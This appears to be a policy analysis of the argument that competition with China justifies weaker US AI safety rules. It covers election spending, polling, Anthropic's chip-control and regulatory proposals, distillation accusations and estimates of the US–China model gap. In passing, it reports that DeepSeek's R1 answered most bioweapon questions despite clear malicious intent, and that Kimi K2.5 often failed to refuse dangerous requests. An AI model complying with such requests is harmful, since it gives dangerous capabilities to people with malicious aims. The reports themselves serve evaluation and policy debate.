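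According to Dragu (2026), the House committee relied partly on a Bitcoin Policy Institute report alleging influence through foreign state media, a network aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, and donations from foreign billionaires. Each allegation needs its own evidence, because state media publish openly and a foreign billionaire may have no connection to Beijing. In August, Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported on a bot farm on X, which is closer to the covert campaign the industry had described.

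The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a more defensible version of the claim in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, arguing that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have "aggressively amplified" American opponents of data centers. This is consistent with OpenAI's findings and with the view of Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, who told Capelouto that Chinese state media were probably "riding that wave" of existing division. This evidence does not establish that China created the opposition, or that the opposition would be much smaller without Chinese help.

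### The November midterms

By November, data centers had become a bigger election issue than the race with China. Stan reported that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. The AI industry spent more on this race than on any other competitive general election. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

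AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, but mostly avoided close races in the autumn. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, most of it on safe seats.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs together had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. But crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million in spending, so the combined record is weak evidence about AI money in particular.

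Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. A national swing against Republicans could explain much of that, so the losses aren't a clear victory for AI regulation either. The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought about data centers, because people voted on data centers directly. Still, someone can vote against a data center because of the water and electricity it uses and also want the United States to stay ahead of China.

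Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still affect legislators who never faced an attack ad. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute at New York University, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers would probably listen to an industry that could spend heavily again, and that they "may be afraid" of angering it. If so, super PACs could help the industry win votes in Congress without persuading the public. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left.

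### How the wording of a poll changes the answer

In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project about the trade-off that the candidate ads avoided. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Schmidt's group, which sponsored the poll, had no obvious reason to want that result, since it worries about losing to China.

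Supporters of the China argument could fairly object that the Gallup result covers going more slowly but not losing to China, which is the outcome they care about most. Someone might accept a month's delay while the United States is well ahead but reject it if it would let China take the lead.

The AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger regulation, included a question about international competition in a poll of about 1,000 Americans in the summer of 2024. About three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. However, the question described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave people worried about China a reason to choose it.

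An industry group could bias the question the other way by describing the same rule as paperwork that Chinese companies would not have to complete. Both descriptions assume an answer to whether the rule makes the country safer, which is disputed.

A survey experiment could measure the argument's effect more directly. Researchers would ask three randomly assigned groups whether they support the same rule, such as a required safety test before release. The first group would read only the rule, the second would also read a warning that the rule could help China catch up, and the third would read both the warning and a reply to it. The difference in support between the first two groups would measure the warning's effect, and comparing them with the third would show how much of that effect remains after a reply. The question would need to state the expected delay, because a voter might accept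 a test that takes two weeks and oppose one that takes a year.

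## Why do some developers want both safety rules and tighter chip controls?

The Gallup poll did not cover what Americans would want if safety rules let China catch up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants to restrict China's supply of chips so that American developers can take more care without falling behind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the first step of the China argument, that the American lead matters for security, but he wants more rules on developers at home. Each company's position, including Anthropic's, suits its business. Nvidia also cites the rivalry with China but opposes export controls, while OpenAI supports limits on chips for China but has asked Washington to override state safety rules.

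### How a lead could buy time for safety

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's benefits, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy, since it also helps governments with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed, as his "current guess", an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that its adversaries would eventually decide they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

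Three months later, DeepSeek's cheap R1 model led people to ask whether chip controls still mattered. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered more. He observed that larger training runs produce better models. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching each level, by his guess about fourfold a year. But smarter models are so valuable that companies spend the savings on training even better ones. If the United States and China know the same methods, the one with more chips still gets the better model.

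He also thought people had exaggerated how cheap DeepSeek's work was. V3, the model underneath R1, performed close to the level of American models that were seven to ten months older. He estimated that a year of normal progress would cut the training cost to about a quarter, and that V3's weaker performance would halve it again. A training cost one eighth that of the year-old American models would therefore have fit the trend.

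DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei did not think export controls could prevent purchases on that scale, but he thought they could keep China from getting millions of chips, because $100 billion of trade is much harder to hide than $1 billion. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would require that many chips and would probably be built in 2026 or 2027.

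If China got those chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If China didn't get them, he expected the United States and its allies to lead a "unipolar" world, at least temporarily. He thought they might then keep their lead, because AI systems can help build smarter ones. This is a very strong version of the first step of the China argument.

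Amodei's case for the entente and his DeepSeek essay are mainly about power between states, and neither presents the lead as time for safety work. He added that argument in January 2026, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Industry standards and regulation would govern the race among the democracies' own companies. He considered any substantial slowdown untenable because he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to join. By September, however, he and rival executives were publicly supporting slower development.

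Amodei answers the third step of the China argument with chip controls. American safety rules may not slow Chinese developers, but a shortage of chips can. If controls added a year to the American lead and safety testing shortened it by a month, the United States would be eleven months further ahead than with neither policy.

The calculation fails if China gets the chips anyway or learns to do without them. Chip controls also do nothing for safety by themselves, since an American developer could use all the extra time to try to overtake other American developers. Amodei's plan therefore also needs domestic rules that make companies use that time for safety.

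### What Anthropic asked for in March 2025

Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its submission on the AI Action Plan on 6 March, a week before OpenAI's. It asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Models were generating large amounts of text during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which they improve by getting rewards for good answers.

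Anthropic also wanted to tighten the Biden administration's diffusion rule. Buyers in the rule's middle tier of countries could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, without a license, and these orders did not count toward their country's cap. Anthropic considered this a smuggling risk and asked for a lower threshold, but left the number to the agencies that review export licenses.

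Anthropic proposed requiring countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked for more enforcement funding and for export restrictions on some model weights, which are a model's trained parameters.

Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, work with developers to create national security tests, and acquire classified computing facilities to run them. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the questions showed clear malicious intent. Anthropic acknowledged that R1 was not itself directly dangerous in this way.

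The company wrote that the government should first build the capacity to assess whether AI systems posed critical national security risks, then require tests if the evidence showed that they did. Unlike OpenAI, it did not ask for preemption or liability protections in return.

Anthropic's other requests resembled those of its rivals. It expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. It wanted faster permits and warned that developers might otherwise move abroad, where foreign powers could steal or disrupt their technology. This argument uses foreign competition to call for lighter regulation, though of power plants and data centers. Anthropic also wanted agencies to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to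 it. That would create a large market for Claude and its competitors.

### Opposing the moratorium, then setting terms for preemption

In its July 2025 response to the Action Plan, Anthropic called the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt an instrument". It shared the industry's worry about a burdensome patchwork of state rules and preferred a single national standard that would require developers to report on their safety testing. But it opposed blocking state laws if Congress failed to act.

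Anthropic also disputed the second step of the China argument. It said it had released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for weapons development, and that, "far from slowing innovation", such measures helped it build better models. It did not compare this release with one that lacked the protections. Six months later, Amodei acknowledged a "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI safely and staying ahead of authoritarian countries. This view is more consistent with the case for a buffer, because a buffer is useful only if safety takes time.

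In June 2026, as President Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules, Anthropic called for a "rigorous" federal law first, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacted federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Congress should override only state rules covering the same functions, such as testing frontier models for catastrophic risks. Under this proposal, developers that complied with the federal rules could still be liable under state law.

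The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and to unredacted risk reports. Anthropic offered several options for stopping dangerous models, including an agency that could prohibit developers from releasing more models until they had corrected violations.

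These requests are much stricter than those of March 2025. They are also in tension with Anthropic's earlier concern about a patchwork of state laws. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), summarizing a POLITICO report, describes the company endorsing progressively stricter bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. OpenAI's Chris Lehane was promoting "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching bills. Anthropic's approach may produce stronger rules sooner, but also more differences between states.

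| Document | Date | Requests about China | Requests about domestic AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, section on governance | October 2024 | Block or delay adversaries' access to chips | None |
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | January 2025 | Enforce chip controls and ban the H20 | None |
| Submission to the White House | March 2025 | Control the H20, lower the unlicensed threshold, fund enforcement | Government capacity to test models; required tests if evidence warrants them |
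| Response to the Action Plan | July 2025 | Keep the H20 controls | National transparency standard, no moratorium |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | No chips, chipmaking tools or data centers for China's government | Common legal framework for developers |
| *2028* | May 2026 | Close chip loopholes, stop copying, export American AI | None |
| Advanced AI Framework | June 2026 | Monitor and report copying of models | Independent testing, power to block models, narrow preemption |

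### The 2028 paper

Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the second, Chinese models stay only a few months behind, and China spreads them faster through its economy and military.

Anthropic's evidence that chips matter included a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also described two ways around the controls. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. And Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, because the controls covered chip sales but not remote access.

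In its China paper, Anthropic warned that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and that governments might avoid regulating "for fear of falling behind". This implies that the China argument against regulation would succeed more often as the gap narrowed. Yet the paper's three requests were to close the chip loopholes, stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and promote exports of American AI. A senator could support all three and still vote against every safety rule. Anthropic published its domestic proposals the following month, but the China paper did not describe them.

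### The accusations of copying

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of the company's terms of service and its restrictions on access from China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1 percent.

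Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and account data, and said that other companies had seen some of the same activity. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned Anthropic's standing to complain, noting that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books. The settlement makes it harder for Anthropic to present unauthorized copying as something only Chinese developers do, though it does not make the fraudulent accounts legitimate.

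Anthropic used the accusations to argue for chip controls, since a company needs chips to distill a model on a large scale. A year earlier, Amodei had taken no position on whether DeepSeek copied American models and credited its engineers with impressive innovations. He defended the controls then by arguing that talented engineers would be a greater threat with more chips. Both arguments may be right, but together they make Chinese progress a reason for the controls whether it comes from invention or copying. A Chinese company training a leading model on Chinese chips would be better evidence against the controls.

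Copying also shortens the buffer that Amodei hopes to create. If Chinese developers can learn from each new American model soon after its release, chip controls will delay them less than the effect on training alone would suggest. But copying supports the objection that slowing American developers slows Chinese ones too.

### Dropping the promise to pause

The day after publishing those accusations, Anthropic loosened one of its own safety commitments. Under earlier versions of its responsible scaling policy, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic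 said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, but would try to follow them whenever it was confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. It said that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy's introduction and its recommendations for the industry refer to other AI developers in general and do not mention China. Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Since Anthropic's strongest competitors are American, that explanation applies to OpenAI and Google at least as well as to DeepSeek.

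China was part of Amodei's thinking at the time. In his January essay, he wrote that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI even if every company in the democratic world stopped. But Anthropic's stated reasons for the new policy would apply even if every frontier developer were American.

The reasoning is much like the China argument, in which restraint slows the careful party, its rivals carry on, and everyone ends up less safe. But Anthropic concludes that governments should bind all developers at once. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that he had hoped voluntary policies would become a "floor" for regulation if there was enough political will, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if there wasn't. By February 2026, California and New York had passed disclosure laws, but neither replaced Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic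 later clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That leaves the decision to a company under commercial pressure, which is a good reason to want a law.

### Nvidia's opposite conclusion

Nvidia uses the rivalry with China to oppose chip controls, the rule that Anthropic most wants. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. On this view, Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which then has more revenue to improve its chips and compete in other countries. David Sacks made a similar argument inside the White House.

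The argument against chip controls has the same structure as the China argument against safety rules, but it is stronger in one respect. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips leaves Chinese customers looking for another supplier, whereas a California safety law does not directly create a customer for DeepSeek.

In April 2025, President Trump's administration began requiring a license to sell the H20 to China, as Anthropic had asked, but it reversed course in July. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Amodei responded to arguments for such sales in his essay the following month. He compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The comparison assumes that advanced chips are like weapons, which Nvidia disputes.

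In July, Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But it said Huawei struggled to produce enough of them, and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. That speed limits how quickly a model can generate text. Anthropic also argued that Beijing would try to build its own chip industry whatever Washington did, so selling chips to China would not keep it dependent on American ones for long.

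For support, Anthropic's 2028 paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed concerns that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. His company wants to buy the chips, so he has a reason to play down those concerns. Anthropic was suspicious of Chinese officials who call the controls futile because they might be trying to influence American policy, and it should be equally cautious about the executive's claims.

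Ding, a researcher who doesn't sell chips, has made part of Nvidia's argument. He argues that general-purpose technologies change economies and armies slowly, and that electricity took decades to transform militaries. If AI affects national power only after ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and controls that encourage it to do so look worse. Amodei thinks the critical period will fall within the next several years, while China still cannot make frontier chips in quantity. So the two could agree that controls speed up Huawei's progress and still disagree about whether this matters. The fast progress of AI models during 2026 supports Amodei's view of how soon powerful systems will arrive. It is weaker evidence about how quickly armies and companies can reorganize to use them, which is what Ding studies.

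OpenAI's position falls between Anthropic's and Nvidia's. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about keeping chips from China but was closer to Nvidia on sales to other countries. Unlike Anthropic, it also cited competition with China to argue against state safety rules. An American developer can therefore support chip controls without accepting Amodei's claim that the time gained should be used for safety work.

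### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

Chip controls do not keep Chinese models out of the United States. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take companies years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

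The security risk depends on how a company uses the model. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers does not have to send data to China. It can also retrain the model, as the American search company Perplexity did to offer a version of R1 without the Chinese censorship. Hidden weaknesses are harder to deal with, because a company may not know what to look for. The chairs' proposal to keep the models out of sensitive infrastructure addresses that risk fairly well, since a hidden weakness could do the most damage there.

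Anthropic also objects that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and use it for cyberattacks or weapons. In the 2028 paper, it cited an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse dangerous requests far more often than leading American models. This is a serious concern, but limits on American companies would do little about it, because criminals could still download the same files. The objection also applies to American open-weight models, which the chairs wanted more of.

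But restrictions on business use would protect American developers' sales. Anthropic wrote in May that companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than the best closed models. Even if that was still true in November, the House report shows that these Chinese models had become a real alternative for large American customers. Excluding Chinese models from federal work would leave more of it for developers like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

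The chairs' other proposal, good American open models, would reduce dependence on China but would also compete with Claude and ChatGPT on price. Anthropic's 2028 paper calls for exporting "trusted" American hardware and models but does not ask for American open models. A developer worried only about Chinese influence would have good reason to support both.

### How far does self-interest explain Anthropic's position?

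Anthropic's chip proposals would cost Nvidia and some foreign data centers money, but Anthropic would give up very little. It does not sell Claude in China, so it loses no Chinese customers when relations worsen. Chips that Nvidia cannot send to China are available to American buyers, which helps when supplies are short. If controls weaken Chinese models, American developers also face less competition from cheap substitutes.

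Anthropic could also benefit from its safety proposals, because it already publishes safety reports and would have less new work to do than a competitor that does not. Amodei wrote that people had warned him against criticizing government policy, but that Anthropic's valuation had grown more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. The growth may be unrelated to this advocacy, but it is no sign that the advocacy hurt the company much.

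Some evidence does suggest that the developers are sincere. Amodei was already calling for limits on chips in October 2024, so he did not invent the policy to deal with DeepSeek's success. OpenAI's main requests also predated that success, though the timing doesn't prove that either company was sincere. Anthropic's rejection of legal immunity is stronger evidence, because the terms it proposed could do it real harm if Congress adopted them. Companies would have to follow stricter rules than OpenAI had offered to accept and would still be open to lawsuits. Independent evaluators would also be allowed to publish criticism of Anthropic.

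The US government has also applied export controls to Anthropic, which favors them. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called this extension of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026)), and it ended the restrictions on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026)).

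In March 2025 Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". The order went much further and covered foreigners' use of a model, including use by the company's own foreign employees. The episode shows that a developer that asks for stronger security powers risks being harmed by them, even when its competitors are the intended target. It is not evidence of altruism, because Anthropic did not volunteer for that loss.

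### The risk of feeding the race

Some critics think Anthropic is sincere but that its advocacy makes AI more dangerous. Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Current Affairs criticized Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying AI to the American military.

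The entente supports the critics' case because it aims to give democracies military superiority and get their adversaries to give up competing. A Chinese official who read that plan and believed AI would soon decide the balance of power would have good reason to spend more and test less. If China did speed up, the policy meant to create Amodei's buffer would shrink it, and American opponents of regulation could cite China's progress as proof that the United States had no time for safety rules.

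Anthropic replies that the competition already exists. Beijing launched its main programs to build a domestic chip industry years before the controls, so Washington did not cause China's desire for self-reliance, though the controls may still have made Beijing try harder. Anthropic also says that it wants talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that these are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, because a large lead gives the country more influence.

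Ding doubts that a large lead is necessarily safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that adding competitors to an AI race makes it more dangerous in some conditions and less so in others. The result concerns the number of competitors, so it bears only indirectly on whether a two-year lead over China is safer than a two-month one. His point about cooperation is more direct. If the two countries ever agree to limit dangerous AI, each will need a way to check that the other is complying, and one proposal is to build the checks into the chips. If export controls push China to design and make its own chips, the United States will find it harder to verify compliance.

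## Does the China argument hold up?

Anthropic and Nvidia reach opposite conclusions about chips partly because they disagree about how long the American lead will last and how much it matters. Whether competition with China is a good reason to reject a safety rule depends on the same questions, and on how much the rule would delay American developers.

Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead at eight months or less, so a year-long halt to training that China did not join would probably end that lead. Requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents would barely affect it. Requiring a test before release would have an effect somewhere in between, depending mainly on whether developers had to stop work on the next model while they waited.

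### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that giving up rules for speed makes sense only if three assumptions hold. The first is that developing faster for a time produces a lead that rivals can't quickly close. The second is that rules delay developers or raise their costs enough to matter. The third is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than fast, lightly regulated release takes away. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and favors stronger regulation, concludes that all three are false.

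The assumptions roughly match three of the China argument's four steps. Abiri addresses the other step, that Chinese developers escape such rules, when he discusses the burdens of regulation.

He attacks a more extreme position than most companies took. He defines it as the belief that every extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk oversight could remove. But OpenAI offered voluntary testing when it opposed state laws, and Altman told senators that self-regulation was not enough. Someone can reject this belief and still think a particular rule would take too long.

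### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Commerce Department's AI testing center estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI scored the models with a method adapted from school exams, which estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. The tasks came from five fields, including cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics, and each field counted equally. V4 Pro scored 800, similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

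DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months, mainly because the company used different tests. On one public set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can leak into the training data. A test also can't show how far apart strong models are if they all score almost 100 percent. Although CAISI belongs to a government that wants an American lead, its estimate is more reliable because it committed to its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to report.

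Other comparisons show wider gaps on private tests. Many compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these comparisons are a rough substitute for comparing countries. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index so that 60 percent of it relied on private questions or answers. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, though it still beat every American model on one of the nine tests.

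An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had convinced some observers in July that the US had lost its lead. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Policymakers had been relying on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China had caught up.

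A week after K3's release, British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network in which K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. K3 never ran its own code on the target, but the leading models did for 20 of the flaws on average. On a broader set of cyber tests, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

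Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. The gap grows between releases and shrinks with each new one, so any single figure depends partly on the date.

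| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, partly on private tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's results, as reported by CAISI | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tests only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
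| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days, or 64 at release |

These estimates suggest a lead of roughly two to eight months in 2026, and probably a longer one on unfamiliar tasks. None of them measures the lead in unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. Rankings of open-weight models also leave out Chinese models that companies offer only as a service, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

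### A short lead that keeps moving

The US lead has already lasted for years, which is the best evidence that it can continue. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. In its data, which run to December 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The United States also has far more resources. By Abiri's figures, it had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

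Abiri replies that these advantages have not kept rivals from catching up. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. He attributes this to open publication, researchers changing jobs and falling costs. The price of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold in about two years.

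His figures probably exaggerate the change. Good models were nearing the maximum score on MMLU, so the gap had to shrink. The figures also stop in early 2025, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January of that year, when DeepSeek released R1. Falling costs also help American developers.

Abiri and Epoch AI can both be right. Chinese developers need only months to match a particular American model, but by then American developers have built a better one. This partly supports the China argument, because a rule that slowed the next model would shrink the American lead. But it undermines the idea that the United States could win first and regulate later, because no period of deregulation is likely to produce a permanent lead that would let Congress regulate without giving up any speed.

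### What rules cost a developer

A rule can slow a developer by occupying its specialists or by making it wait, and waiting sets it back further when models improve quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month. In 2026, closed models led open-weight ones by an average of eight points and four months, which implies progress of about two points a month. If progress has sped up that much, a month's delay now sets a developer back about twice as many points as it used to.

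Supporters of the China argument have been less specific about how long state laws would delay developers, but the penalties are easier to assess. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue below which developers have lighter reporting duties. A fine that small could not cripple a frontier developer, though this comparison doesn't measure how much staff time the law takes.

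Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, but much of his evidence compares one kind of regulation with another. For instance, he cites a British program that let financial companies test products under supervision and cut the time to get authorization by 40 percent compared with the regulator's usual process. Companies needed authorization in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show that innovation is faster with an approval requirement than without one.

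His example from medicine has the same problem. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But even a 9.9-month review of an AI model would use up an eight-month lead.

Some of Abiri's other evidence is only loosely related to AI laws. He presents as early data on AI rules a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors valued clear regulation, but the survey was about digital assets. He also cites IBM's report that data standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, which concerns the company's own procedures. Environmental rules may well encourage innovation, as he says, because they create demand for cleaner products, but a duty to report safety incidents doesn't create a similar market.

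Abiri's argument is stronger on Europe, Senator Cruz's main example of the damage regulation does. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that European digital rules impose real costs, especially on small companies. But she attributes much more of the gap between the European and American technology industries to Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policies and rigid labor markets. If she is right, copying one European disclosure rule would not make the American technology industry as weak as Europe's.

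Abiri also acknowledges that bad rules can be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. The recent frontier laws reduce this problem by applying mainly to large developers.

How much delay a rule causes depends heavily on whether it requires disclosure or permission. Under a transparency law such as SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, lawyers and safety staff can write the required documents while engineers keep working, and the company still decides when to release its model. Under a system of approval before release, such as the one in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the company has to wait for an agency's decision. If the agency is short of staff or asks for more tests, the wait could be much longer than planned. Evidence that disclosure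 rules cause little delay is therefore of little use in estimating how much delay an approval system would cause.

### China's own rules

In a January 2025 post quoted by Abiri, David Sacks dismissed the idea that China would regulate its own developers. He complained that President Biden's executive order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

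China does have binding rules on AI. Regulations from 2022 require labels on some synthetic media. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms with the government, pass security assessments and keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

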